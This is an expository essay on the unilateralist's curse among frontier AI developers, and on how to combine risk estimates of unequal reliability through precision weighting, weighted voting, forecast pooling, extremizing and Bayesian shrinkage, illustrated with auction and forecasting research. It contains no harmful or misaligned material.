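# Unequal Information and Judgment Among the Actors Able to Build Frontier AI

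## What does the unilateralist's curse model assume about what each actor knows?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harmful steps to be taken too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can take them alone. Each actor judges for itself whether a step would do good. Some overestimate its value and some underestimate it, and the step goes ahead as soon as one actor's estimate is favourable. Harmful steps therefore become more common as the number of actors grows, even if nobody in the group is selfish or careless. The standard model comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one concludes that it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, and the global temperature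 drops by almost a degree. The paper also gives the real case of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, reportedly remarking that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not.

Building or deploying a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general AI systems of its time) looks like a step of this kind. Several organisations can do it without the others' consent, and the consequences could reach everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that the curse applies to AI development, so that the least cautious actor determines the outcome. That wording is looser than the model, in which all the actors are equally cautious. They all want the common good and demand the same evidence before acting, and the one most likely to act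 is the one that most overestimates the value of acting. The model also assumes that they are equally well informed, which is much harder to believe of the organisations that build AI.

### The winner's curse

The idea came from auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so badly. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out their argument. Several companies bid for a tract whose oil is worth the same to all of them, and each asks its own experts to estimate that value. Even if the estimates are right on average, they vary widely because oil is hard to measure from above, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. It then pays more than the tract is worth, or at least earns less than it expected.

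The argument holds only if the actors are estimating a common value, meaning one that is the same for all of them. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. Each bidder's valuation there is a matter of taste, so the winner has no shared value to overestimate.

Max Bazerman and William Samuelson tested the effect on business students in Boston, in an experiment that Thaler describes. In 48 auctions, they sold jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In laboratory auctions, John Kagel and his colleagues found that bidders became more aggressive when they faced more rivals, although they should have become more careful. With three to five bidders, the winners made about 65% of the profit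 that theory predicts for rational bidders. With six or seven, they lost 88 cents per auction, where theory predicted a profit of $4.68.

Bostrom and colleagues kept this structure but replaced the bidder's goal of private gain with the goal of benefiting everyone. A unilateralist with that goal still makes the bidder's mistake of acting on an overestimate.

### The model step by step

The model has N actors, each deciding whether to take the same step. The step has a true value V*, which is positive if the step would serve the common good and negative if it would do harm, and which does not depend on who takes it. No actor observes V*. Each forms an estimate equal to V* + d, where d is a random error. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution, with cumulative distribution function F(x), the chance that an error is no larger than x. An actor takes the step if its estimate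 is positive and does nothing if its estimate is negative.

Now take a harmful step, so that V* is below zero. An actor correctly holds back when V* + d is not positive, which is to say when d is no larger than −V*. The chance of that is F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N actors hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is what remains:

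P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

As long as F(−V*) is less than one, its Nth power approaches zero as N grows, so P approaches one. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves this and gives the one exception. If errors have an upper limit and the step's harm exceeds that limit, no actor can make a mistake big enough for the step to look worthwhile.

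The paper's main example uses normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a step whose true value, V*, is −1. A lone actor wrongly goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 29.2% with two actors, 49.9% with four, 57.8% with five and 82.2% with ten. (Bostrom and colleagues write that four actors take the chance past 50%. The exact figure is just under 50%, but the difference doesn't affect their argument.) The odds are about even with four actors because the highest of their estimates is on average 1.03 above the true value, which puts it close to zero, the threshold for acting.

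The same rule almost never fails when the step is good. If V* = +1, five actors miss the opportunity only if all five underestimate its value by more than a standard deviation, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. A harmful step, by contrast, can result from a single actor's mistake. The error runs in the other direction when any single actor can block a step, as with a veto in the United Nations Security Council, and good steps then happen too rarely.

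The formula depends on three assumptions about what the actors know. First, it uses the same F for all N actors, which treats them as equally reliable. Second, it multiplies their probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent. Third, it assumes that each actor relies only on its own estimate. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the result depends on actors drawing no conclusion from the fact that nobody else has gone ahead.

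### Noise, bias, information and judgment

The *noise* in an estimate is the spread of its errors, usually measured by the standard deviation, sigma. Noise matters as much as the number of actors. With the same five actors and the same harmful step, cutting sigma from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance that somebody goes ahead from 57.8% to 10.9%, while raising sigma from 1 to 2 increases that chance to 84.2%. *Precision* is one divided by sigma squared, so sigmas of 1, 0.5 and 2 correspond to precisions of 1, 4 and 0.25. Higher precision means a more reliable estimate.

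*Bias* is error that goes consistently in one direction. Lab staff who consistently overrate their own product are biased, even if their estimates vary little. In the paper's examples, the errors average zero, so no actor is biased. The group still leans towards action because it acts on its highest estimate, and the highest of several unbiased estimates is usually too high. Bostrom and colleagues connect this to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on why majorities tend to be right. Adding people brings the average estimate closer to the truth but pushes the highest estimate further above it.

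Bias would be a source of error in addition to the curse. Bostrom and colleagues note that if actors lean towards optimism, even a single actor may be likely to go wrong. Pessimism offers some protection, but each new actor still raises the chance of a wrongful step so long as a large overestimate remains possible. In the coin jar auctions, for example, the average student guessed too low, but the winners still overpaid.

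An actor's error can come from its *information*, the evidence it holds, or from its *judgment*, how well it turns that evidence into an estimate. The 2016 model combines both in d. A lab that has excellent test results but reads them complacently and an academic who reasons carefully from a thin public record could be equally reliable in the model. Sharing data can fix a lack of information but does little for poor judgment, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that people often still disagree after everyone has been fully briefed and had a chance to deliberate.

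### What the remedies take for granted

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes a general "principle of conformity", under which actors who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. The paper describes several ways to achieve this, which differ in how much the actors need to know.

The most direct approach is to share evidence and reasoning. Ideally, the actors pool everything and act on the group's best joint estimate of V*. A note in the 2013 version specifies that this estimate is the plain average of the individual ones, which is correct only because the individual estimates are equally noisy. If one actor's estimate were far more precise than the rest, a plain average would give it too little weight.

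Actors who cannot communicate can raise the *threshold*, the level an estimate must reach before its holder acts. Each actor asks what the step is probably worth if everyone else has declined to take it, much as sensible bidders bid below their own valuation. To calculate the best threshold, Bostrom and colleagues need a *prior*, the actors' estimate before they see any evidence. They assume that V* is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise also has variance 1. The best threshold is then 0.54 for two actors and about 1 for four. With four actors and V* = −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of a wrongful step from 49.9% to 8.8%.

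This remedy requires each actor to know N, the size of the noise and the prior, and to be able to count on the others to follow the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a note that real actors are likely to have different priors, overlapping information and no firm idea of how many others there are. They say the model could accommodate this but would become far more complex, and they do not develop that version.

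A majority vote requires less knowledge, because nobody has to know sigma. If everyone who could take the step votes on it and abides by the result, the outcome follows the median estimate, so one very optimistic actor can't decide it alone. Somebody still has to know who the voters are, and giving each of them one vote makes most sense when they are about equally reliable. The paper leaves open whether people who cannot take the step should vote as well. Where a real vote is impossible, each actor can imagine one and act only if it expects a majority in favour, though this works only as well as the actor can guess the others' views. A looser form of collective decision has worked at least once. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines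 in February 1975.

Another rule is that the tallest actor follows its own estimate and everyone else abstains. Bostrom and colleagues do not recommend this, and doubt that anyone would adopt it, but it shows that any rule that leaves the decision to one actor removes the effect of numbers, however arbitrary the choice of actor. In the model, it makes no difference which actor is chosen because all of them estimate equally well. Without that assumption, the error rate depends on who happens to be tallest. With V* = −1, a tallest actor whose sigma is 0.5 wrongly acts 2.3% of the time, and one whose sigma is 2 does so 30.9% of the time.

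The table shows the percentage chance that the step goes ahead under each rule, given the model's assumptions, five actors and sigma = 1.

| Rule | Harmful step (V* = −1) | Good step (V* = +1) | What the rule relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each actor follows its own estimate | 57.8% | 99.99% | Nothing beyond one's own estimate |
| Higher threshold (about 1.13) | about 8% | about 95% | Known N, known noise, a shared prior |
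| Tallest decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | Knowing who is tallest; equal noise, or the choice of actor matters |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% | A known list of voters; roughly equal noise |
| Plain average of all estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% | Honest sharing; equal noise |

The two rules that use everyone's estimate perform best when the step is harmful and lose little performance when it is good. They also weight every estimate equally, so knowing whose estimates deserve more weight could improve them the most.

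### Where the curse matters most

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to existing laws and customs where these already restrain lone action. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks this remedy covers a large share of ordinary cases. He accepts the theory but doubts that it often matters in practice. He argues that a chemist who finds a promising anti-malaria molecule with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, since the later stages of drug development exist to catch side effects. Many cities could afford to put sulphates into the stratosphere, but he thinks it very unlikely that one would do so over the rest of the world's objections, because countries settle such matters through long and tedious negotiation.

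On this view, the curse deserves attention where no later safeguard will catch the mistake. Armstrong identifies three such areas, which are tail risks (small chances of extreme harm), weakly regulated fields, and new technologies. Tail-risk disasters are so rare that there is little data on them, so estimates rest on models and different actors reach very different views. The noise in their estimates, sigma, is therefore large. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The scientists relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with closely aligned priorities, but these safeguards were made for ordinary laboratory problems. For weak regulation, he cites leaded petrol, which no government of the 1920s was equipped to stop. With new technologies, he worries most about large companies, which can spread a product so widely and quickly that regulators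 may be unable to withdraw it.

Armstrong placed future AI, which he expressly distinguished from the AI of 2016, in all three categories. He reasons from examples and does not measure how often institutions catch errors, so his confidence about the ordinary cases is hard to check. The flu case is slight evidence against it, since reviews existed there but, by his own account, were the wrong ones. His argument about tail risks does not depend on that confidence, and it makes unequal information more important, because where data are scarce, an actor with some unpublished data may know much more than the others.

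### Who does not fit the assumption of equal information

Auction theorists have long studied bidders with unequal information. *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* examines American offshore leases sold between 1959 and 1969 that lay next to tracts where a company had already found a deposit. The bidding suggests that the owners of the neighbouring tracts knew more about the leases than other firms did. Since Robert Wilson's work of the 1960s and 1970s, auction theory has treated such sales as different in kind from sales with equally informed bidders. People do not reliably adjust when they learn that someone else knows more. Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, report that bidders in experiments suffered the winner's curse just as badly when they knew that an insider had the exact value. Those experiments took place in a laboratory with small sums at stake, so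 the finding applies only loosely to AI companies.

The leading lab is the closest equivalent in frontier AI to the neighbouring owner. It holds *internal evidence*, meaning unpublished knowledge about its own models and practices, such as test results, failures during training, and how well its safeguards work in use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will encourage secrecy, which would widen the gap between what a lab knows and what everyone else can see.

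A *late entrant* is an actor that reaches a level of capability after others have. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that as AI systems able to help with AI research spread, more actors can do frontier development. In the 2016 model, each newcomer adds one to N and has the same F as everyone else. A real newcomer may lack the experience that taught earlier developers what can go wrong, which would make its estimates noisier than theirs. It may also arrive unnoticed, so nobody knows what N is.

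The model leaves out *outside estimators*, the forecasters, academics, evaluators and others who judge the risks of AI but cannot build a frontier system. N counts only *capable actors*, those able to take the step. Some outside estimators may have better judgment than any lab but far less information. Their estimates, however good, change what happens only if a capable actor, or somebody with authority over that actor, takes notice of them.

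## How should risk estimates of unequal reliability be combined?

When actors differ in reliability, *precision-weighted pooling* is more accurate than a plain average. It weights each estimate in proportion to its precision (the inverse of its variance), so an actor whose errors have half the standard deviation of another's gets four times the weight. Statisticians have long used the method to combine measurements from good and bad instruments.

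### Weighting by precision

Suppose the actors' errors are still independent, normally distributed and zero on average, but each actor i now has its own standard deviation, σ_i. The pooled estimate is a weighted average in which actor i's estimate has weight w_i. If the weights add up to one, it is unbiased. Because the errors are independent, its variance is the sum of w_i²σ_i² over all actors.

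To find the best weights, imagine moving a little weight from actor A to actor B. The variance changes in proportion to w_Bσ_B² − w_Aσ_A². If this difference is not zero, moving weight one way or the other lowers the variance. The variance is therefore smallest when wσ² is the same for every actor, which makes each weight proportional to 1/σ²:

w_i = (1/σ_i²) / (1/σ_1² + … + 1/σ_N²)

Pooled variance = 1 / (1/σ_1² + … + 1/σ_N²)

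This weighted average has the smallest error variance of any unbiased weighted average and, when the errors are normal, of any unbiased method. The second formula also shows that precisions add, so another independent estimate always improves the pool, however noisy it is, provided that everyone knows how noisy it is.

Three actors might estimate the value of the same step differently. Suppose the first values it at +2 with a sigma of 3, the second at −1 with a sigma of 1, and the third at −2 with a sigma of 2. The simple mean is −0.33, which is close to neutral. The estimates' precisions (1/sigma²) are 0.11, 1 and 0.25, so weighting by precision gives them 8%, 73% and 18% of the weight and produces a pooled value of −0.94. The simple mean has a standard error of 1.25, so it is less reliable than the second actor's estimate alone. The pooled value has a standard error of 0.86.

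Now suppose the first actor wrongly claims a sigma of 0.5. Its weight rises to 76% and the pooled value becomes +1.24, so the group goes ahead. Any claimed sigma below about 1.15 would have made the pooled value positive. The formula now gives the pooled value a standard error of only 0.44, when the true figure is 2.30. Sincere overconfidence would have the same effect as a lie. Self-reported precision can therefore decide the answer, and the actor keenest to go ahead gains most by overstating it.

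The table shows how often three actors with these sigmas would take a harmful step with a true value of −1.

| Rule | Standard error of the deciding estimate | Chance that the harmful step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each actor follows its own estimate | – | 63.3% |
| Plain average | 1.25 | 21.1% |
| Most precise actor decides | 1.00 | 15.9% |
| Precision-weighted pooling | 0.86 | 12.2% |
| The same, but the first actor claims a sigma of 0.5 | 2.30 | 33.2% |

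### Weighting yes-or-no judgments

Sometimes the actors report only a verdict, for or against. If an actor is right with probability p, the best weight for its vote is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds of being right. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), for groups whose members have identical objectives but differ in their ability to identify the right course. Lloyd Shapley had proved it separately in 1979.

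The logarithm appears because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds. A verdict from a judge who is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 9, and one from a judge who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Five 60% judges who agree multiply the odds by about 7.6, so a single 90% judge who disagrees with all five is slightly more likely to be right. A sixth 60% judge who sides with the five raises their figure to about 11.4, which is enough to outweigh the 90% judge.

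Counting the votes of weaker judges can make a group more accurate than its best member. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the example of five judges, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best judges alone. With optimal weights, the vote is right 92.7% of the time. Under those weights, the two best judges decide when they agree, and the other three decide by majority when they don't.

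A judge's best weight depends only on that judge's own reliability, but the judge's influence also depends on who else is voting. If three judges are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the third judge's weight exceeds the other two combined, so the third should decide alone. If the first improves to 65%, simple majority voting becomes the best rule. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that a judge who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight. A negative weight counts the judge's vote toward the opposite answer, which is more likely to be right.

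The rule assumes that both answers are equally likely at the outset and that both mistakes are equally bad. Neither assumption holds for a step that could cause a catastrophe. Shapley and Grofman keep the weights unchanged but require a special majority. For instance, if going ahead wrongly is nine times as bad as holding back wrongly, the weight in favour must exceed the weight against by log 9, which is the weight of one additional judge who is right 90% of the time.

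Voting also discards information, because a vote does not show how strong the evidence behind it is. In the normal model with a true value of +1 or −1, the estimates of actors with sigmas of 0.5, 1 and 2 should be weighted in the ratio 4 to 1 to 0.25, but their votes should be weighted only about 2.3 to 1 to 0.5.

### Bias and shared errors

Precision does not measure an actor's bias. If the group knows the size of the bias, it can subtract it. Otherwise it should count the likely bias as additional error. An actor with a sigma of 0.5 and a bias of 2 has a mean squared error of 4.25 (the variance plus the square of the bias), which makes it slightly less reliable than an unbiased actor with a sigma of 2. Weighting by precision alone would give it sixteen times the unbiased actor's weight. Bostrom and colleagues hoped that majority voting would reduce bias in the group, but they noted that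 this works only if the members' biases are at least partly independent. That condition would fail if every lab had the same commercial reason for optimism.

Random errors can be shared too. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of research, that forecasters often use overlapping information and similar methods, which makes their errors highly correlated. Adding more forecasters then soon stops helping much. If the errors of every pair of actors have a correlation of 0.5, ten equally noisy actors provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them could provide as much as two. A group that wrongly assumes these errors are independent becomes far too confident in its pooled estimate.

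Shared errors also change the best weights. For two unbiased estimates with variances σ_1² and σ_2² and covariance σ_12 (a measure of how far their errors move together), the best weight on the first is

w_1 = (σ_2² − σ_12) / (σ_1² + σ_2² − 2σ_12)

If the errors in two estimates are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the first estimate gets 80% of the weight. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the first gets all the weight, and at higher correlations the second gets a negative weight. This is because the shared error affects the noisier estimate more, so a gap between the two estimates indicates the direction of that error. For more than two estimates, the same calculation uses all the variances and covariances.

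Shapley and Grofman suggest a simpler approach in which judges are sorted into blocs whose members tend to make the same mistakes. The group first finds the best decision rule within each bloc, then weights each bloc as if it were a single judge. Shapley and Grofman consider this a very good approximation even if the blocs remain weakly correlated. Labs that rely on the same safety tests might form one bloc, since they would all miss any danger the tests don't detect.

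Agreement among judges is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how their errors are related. Shapley and Grofman construct an extreme case in which one of three judges is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. A unanimous verdict must then be false. Real groups are more likely to err together than to include a judge who is certain to be wrong, so the more practical danger is that a group will mistake a shared error for independent confirmation.

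### When equal weights do better

Somebody has to estimate the sigmas before using them. Economists have studied this problem since 1969, when Bates and Granger worked out how to combine two forecasts with the smallest possible error. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of the research that followed, found almost unanimous evidence that combining improves accuracy. Simple averages often did about as well as far more elaborate methods. In the M-competition, which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 economic series, two ways of combining forecasts did well, and the simple average was the better of the two. Newbold and Granger had already found in 1974 that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly.

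Economists call this the "forecast combination puzzle", because the best weights should by definition do at least as well as equal ones. Most explanations start from the fact that forecasters have to estimate the best weights from limited data. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes research in which the estimated weights were often further from the true optimum than equal weights were. Old data can also mislead if the process generating the outcomes has since changed, as it may well do in a field as fast-moving as AI.

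If two actors' risk estimates have independent errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the best weights are 80% on the more reliable estimate and 20% on the other. These give a combined variance of 0.8, while equal weights give 1.25. If someone confuses the two actors and puts 80% on the less reliable estimate, the variance is 2.6. Equal weights lose some accuracy but prevent that mistake.

Some evidence favours unequal weights. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five procedures for estimating weights and found two that beat the simple average. Wang and colleagues report that in the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 time series, the second most accurate entry used 42 statistical features of each series to set the weights on nine forecasting methods. Estimated weights can evidently improve forecasts when there are enough data to learn them from.

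Equal weights may also look better than they are because the usual tests miss real differences. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) simulated two forecasts whose best weights were 25% and 75%. With fewer than 1,000 observations, a standard test detected the advantage of these weights over equal ones less than half the time. The puzzle is therefore weak evidence that reliability doesn't matter and stronger evidence that it is hard to measure.

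Equal weights work less well the more the actors differ in reliability. For two independent actors with sigmas of 1 and 1.2, the best weights reduce the variance by only 3% compared with a plain average. With sigmas of 1 and 3, they reduce it by 64%. Once one actor's sigma is more than about 1.7 times the other's, the group would do better to ignore the noisier actor than to average the two equally.

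No lab or forecaster has a track record of hundreds of predictions about AI catastrophes, so nobody can estimate these sigmas directly, though forecasts on other questions may offer some guidance. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) argues that equal performance is a plausible default under such uncertainty. That default is less plausible when one actor is known to have seen important test results that the others have not. Wang and colleagues describe a compromise of estimating the weights and then moving them partway towards equality.

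Votes raise the same difficulty. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) shows that when the judges' abilities are unknown, no rule is best for every possible set of abilities. Putting a short record straight into the log-odds formula is especially dangerous, because a judge who has been right three times out of three gets an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the observed success rate minus one half, which avoids infinite weights but makes less use of a single outstanding judge.

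### Pooling probabilities

Experts often express catastrophic risk as a probability, and there is more than one way to average probabilities. If one actor puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% and another at 10%, the average of the two probabilities is 5.05%. Averaging the log-odds instead and converting the result back into a probability gives 1.04%. With small risks, the choice of method can change the answer nearly fivefold.

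Each method suits a different kind of disagreement. If one actor is right and nobody has any idea which, the group faces an even chance of a 10% risk and a 0.1% risk, so the correct figure is their average, 5.05%. If both actors read the same evidence with some random error in their log-odds, averaging the log-odds makes more sense. A group can also weight either average by reliability, but it then needs some way to check the actors' claims of precision.

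Both methods produce an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, which can be not extreme enough. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the problem with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds. That is also the right combined answer if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, there have been two heads and the chance rises to three quarters. Forecasters often correct for this by *extremizing*, or pushing the pooled probability further from the middle. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes averaging log-odds and then extremizing as a state-of-the-art method.

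A small extremizing adjustment is more likely to help than to harm, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015). But extremizing can move a forecast in the wrong direction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Extremizing usually moves a forecast away from 50%, which would lower this one. But the forecasters' evidence has raised their estimates above the normal 20%, so the pooled forecast should be above 30%.

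AI catastrophe has no agreed equivalent of the 20%. Suppose the pooled estimate is 5% and the group extremizes it by multiplying its distance from the forecasters' starting point, in log-odds, by 1.5. If the forecasters believed the risk was 1% before they saw any evidence, the result is 10.7%. If they started from 50%, the result is 1.2%, lower by a factor of nine.

How much to extremize also depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Ten outside estimators who have read the same published reports share most of their evidence, so their average needs little adjustment. Two labs that have run separate, unpublished tests may share much less. If each lab's tests raised its estimate of the risk, the pooled estimate may need to be higher than either lab's own.

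## Is the actor with the noisiest information the likeliest to go ahead?

When a step is harmful and every actor takes its own estimate at face value, the actor with the noisiest estimate is the most likely to go ahead. But if actors know how noisy their estimates are and start from the view that such steps usually do harm, a very poorly informed actor will almost never act. Most of the danger then comes from actors whose estimates are noisier than they realise.

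### Why noise favours the extremes

Suppose the true value of a step, V*, is −2 and five actors each have a sigma of 1. An actor goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than 2, or two standard deviations. Each actor does so 2.3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five does is 10.9%. If one of the five instead has a sigma of 3, an overestimate of 2 is only two thirds of a standard deviation for that actor, so it goes ahead 25.2% of the time. The chance that at least one actor wrongly goes ahead rises to 31.8%, and the noisy actor is among those that act in about four out of five of those cases.

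The noisy actor is no more optimistic than the others on average, since its errors average zero. It has the highest of the five estimates 37% of the time and the lowest equally often, while each of the other four has the highest 16% of the time. But its pessimistic errors don't change the outcome, because an actor that wrongly believes a bad step would be a disaster holds back, just as it would if it had judged the step correctly.

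If the step is good, however, noise makes an actor less likely to go ahead. With V* = +2, an actor with a sigma of 1 goes ahead 97.7% of the time, and one with a sigma of 3 only 74.8%. As sigma grows, the chance of acting approaches 50% whether the step is good or bad, so the decision depends less on the step's value. The group loses very little when the noisy actor passes up a good step, because another actor will probably take it.

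Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case in which much depended on one poorly known quantity. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought Germany was likely to build a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his decision was a mistake, but it rested on an estimate of German progress that he had little means of checking.

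### When actors discount their own estimates

A careful actor would not take a noisy estimate at face value. It would use *shrinkage*, which means moving the estimate towards the prior, and moving it further the noisier it is. If the prior has mean m and variance τ², and the actor's raw estimate is x, then

adjusted estimate = m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This is precision-weighted pooling again, with the prior as one more estimate. The effect on the actor's decision depends on where the prior lies.

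With a neutral prior (m = 0), shrinkage multiplies the raw estimate by a positive fraction, so it never changes the sign. If τ² is 1, an actor with a sigma of 3 keeps a tenth of its estimate. A raw estimate of +5 becomes +0.5, and the actor still goes ahead. It expects a smaller benefit but makes the same decisions, so the 25.2% and 31.8% above don't change. Shrinkage would help if the actor also required a margin of safety. If the adjusted estimate had to be at least +0.5, this actor would need a raw estimate of at least +5, and its chance of wrongly acting would fall to 1.0%.

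A sceptical prior makes a bigger difference. If m is −1 and τ² is 1, the actors expect a typical step of this kind to do harm, and the adjusted estimate is positive only if the raw estimate is greater than σ². An actor with a σ of 1 needs a raw estimate above 1, and one with a σ of 3 needs a raw estimate above 9. The table gives the percentage chance that an actor wrongly takes a step with V* = −2. *Calibrated* actors are those that know their own σ.

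| True sigma | Estimate taken at face value | Sceptical prior, calibrated | Sceptical prior, actor believes its sigma is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.0003% | practically zero |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.135% | 0.135% |
| 1.4 | 7.9% | 0.234% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.135% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 25.2% | 0.012% | 15.9% |

Among calibrated actors, a moderately informed one is the most likely to err. To act wrongly, an actor must overestimate the step's value by σ² + 2, or σ + 2/σ of its own standard deviations, which is smallest when σ is the square root of 2, about 1.4. A more precise actor rarely makes an error that large, and a noisier one gives its own estimate so little weight that almost no estimate could persuade it to act. The σ at which an actor is most likely to err rises with the harm. Under the same prior, it is 1 for a step with V* = −1 and 2 for a step with V* = −4.

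The last column of the table shows the effect of unrecognised noise. An actor with a sigma of 3 that believes its sigma is 1 goes ahead 15.9% of the time, about 1,300 times as often as an actor that knows its sigma is 3. Even if it believes its sigma is 2, it goes ahead 2.3% of the time. In a group of five with this prior, replacing one calibrated actor of sigma 1 with a calibrated actor of sigma 3 slightly lowers the chance of a wrongful step, from 0.67% to 0.55%. If the replacement instead believes its sigma is 1, the chance rises to 16.3%. So if late entrants do prove noisier than established labs, the harm they add will depend largely on whether they know how noisy their information is.

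Calibration also makes the noisy actor reject good steps. With V* = +2, it goes ahead only 1.0% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a calibrated actor with a sigma of 1. This matters little as long as some better-informed actor can take the step.

The protection also disappears if the prior is favourable. With m = +1, a calibrated actor with a sigma of 3 takes the harmful step 99% of the time, because its evidence is too weak to overturn its initial belief that such steps do good. An actor with a sigma of 1 takes it 15.9% of the time. A developer whose earlier releases all turned out well might start from such a prior. Even if it knew that its safety evidence was poor, it would then have no reason to stop unless it also asked whether those releases were a fair guide to the next one.

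### The optimizer's curse

The same selection of overestimates can happen inside one organisation. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser overestimates the option's value by 0.85 on average.

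Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though less than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007, after a consultant found an error in their simulation. When the options' true values are one unit apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. When they are two units apart, the chooser picks the best one 92% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.21 on average.

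Unequal noise makes the problem worse. If one of the three worthless options has a sigma of 3 and the others keep a sigma of 1, the noisy option has the highest estimate 43% of the time and expected disappointment rises to 1.54. An organisation that ranks its plans by estimated value will therefore tend to favour the plan it understands least.

A lab usually has several plans to choose from, and each one is another chance to overestimate a plan's value. Suppose five labs with a sigma of 1 each consider three plans, all with a true value of −2. If all the errors are independent, the chance that some lab finds some plan worth pursuing is 29.2%, compared with 10.9% when each lab considers a single plan. A lab's errors about its own plans are likely to be related, so the real figure would lie between the two.

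Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which they describe as a form of disciplined scepticism. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a paper published independently a year later also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the statistician learns the prior from a set of comparable cases. This method is well suited to online experiments, in which companies test two versions of a product on randomly chosen users and tend to adopt the changes that appear to work. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, propose shrinkage for these tests because results taken at face value are biased once somebody has selected among them.

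A company with a long record of experiments can see how large a typical effect is. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so labs have to argue for a prior on other grounds. Two labs that had the same evidence and judged equally accurately how noisy it was could still start from different priors and reach opposite decisions.

### What bidders do when others know more

Auctions are the best place to see whether real decision-makers discount noisy estimates, because researchers can compare each bid with the item's actual value. In the coin jar auctions, each student also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the jar's value. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) reports that a range $1 wider lowered the student's bid by only 3 cents, so students hardly allowed for their own stated uncertainty. Winning bids were higher when the winner was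 more uncertain. The evidence is limited because the students received no feedback between auctions and a few wildly inflated bids had a large effect on the average winning bid.

Kagel and Levin (1999), in *Common Value Auctions with Insider Information*, tested unequal information directly in experiments where bidders knew that one of them, the insider, had been told the item's exact value. The others received estimates that could be too high or too low by up to a fixed amount. Kagel and Levin thought the insider's presence might make inexperienced bidders more careful, as people are with a used-car salesman, but it did not.

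When signals could be off by up to $6, less informed bidders lost an average of $1.68 each time they won in auctions with four bidders, and $3.68 in auctions with seven. In the four-bidder auctions, 94% of the highest bids from less informed bidders were too high to be profitable on average, given how the insider bid.

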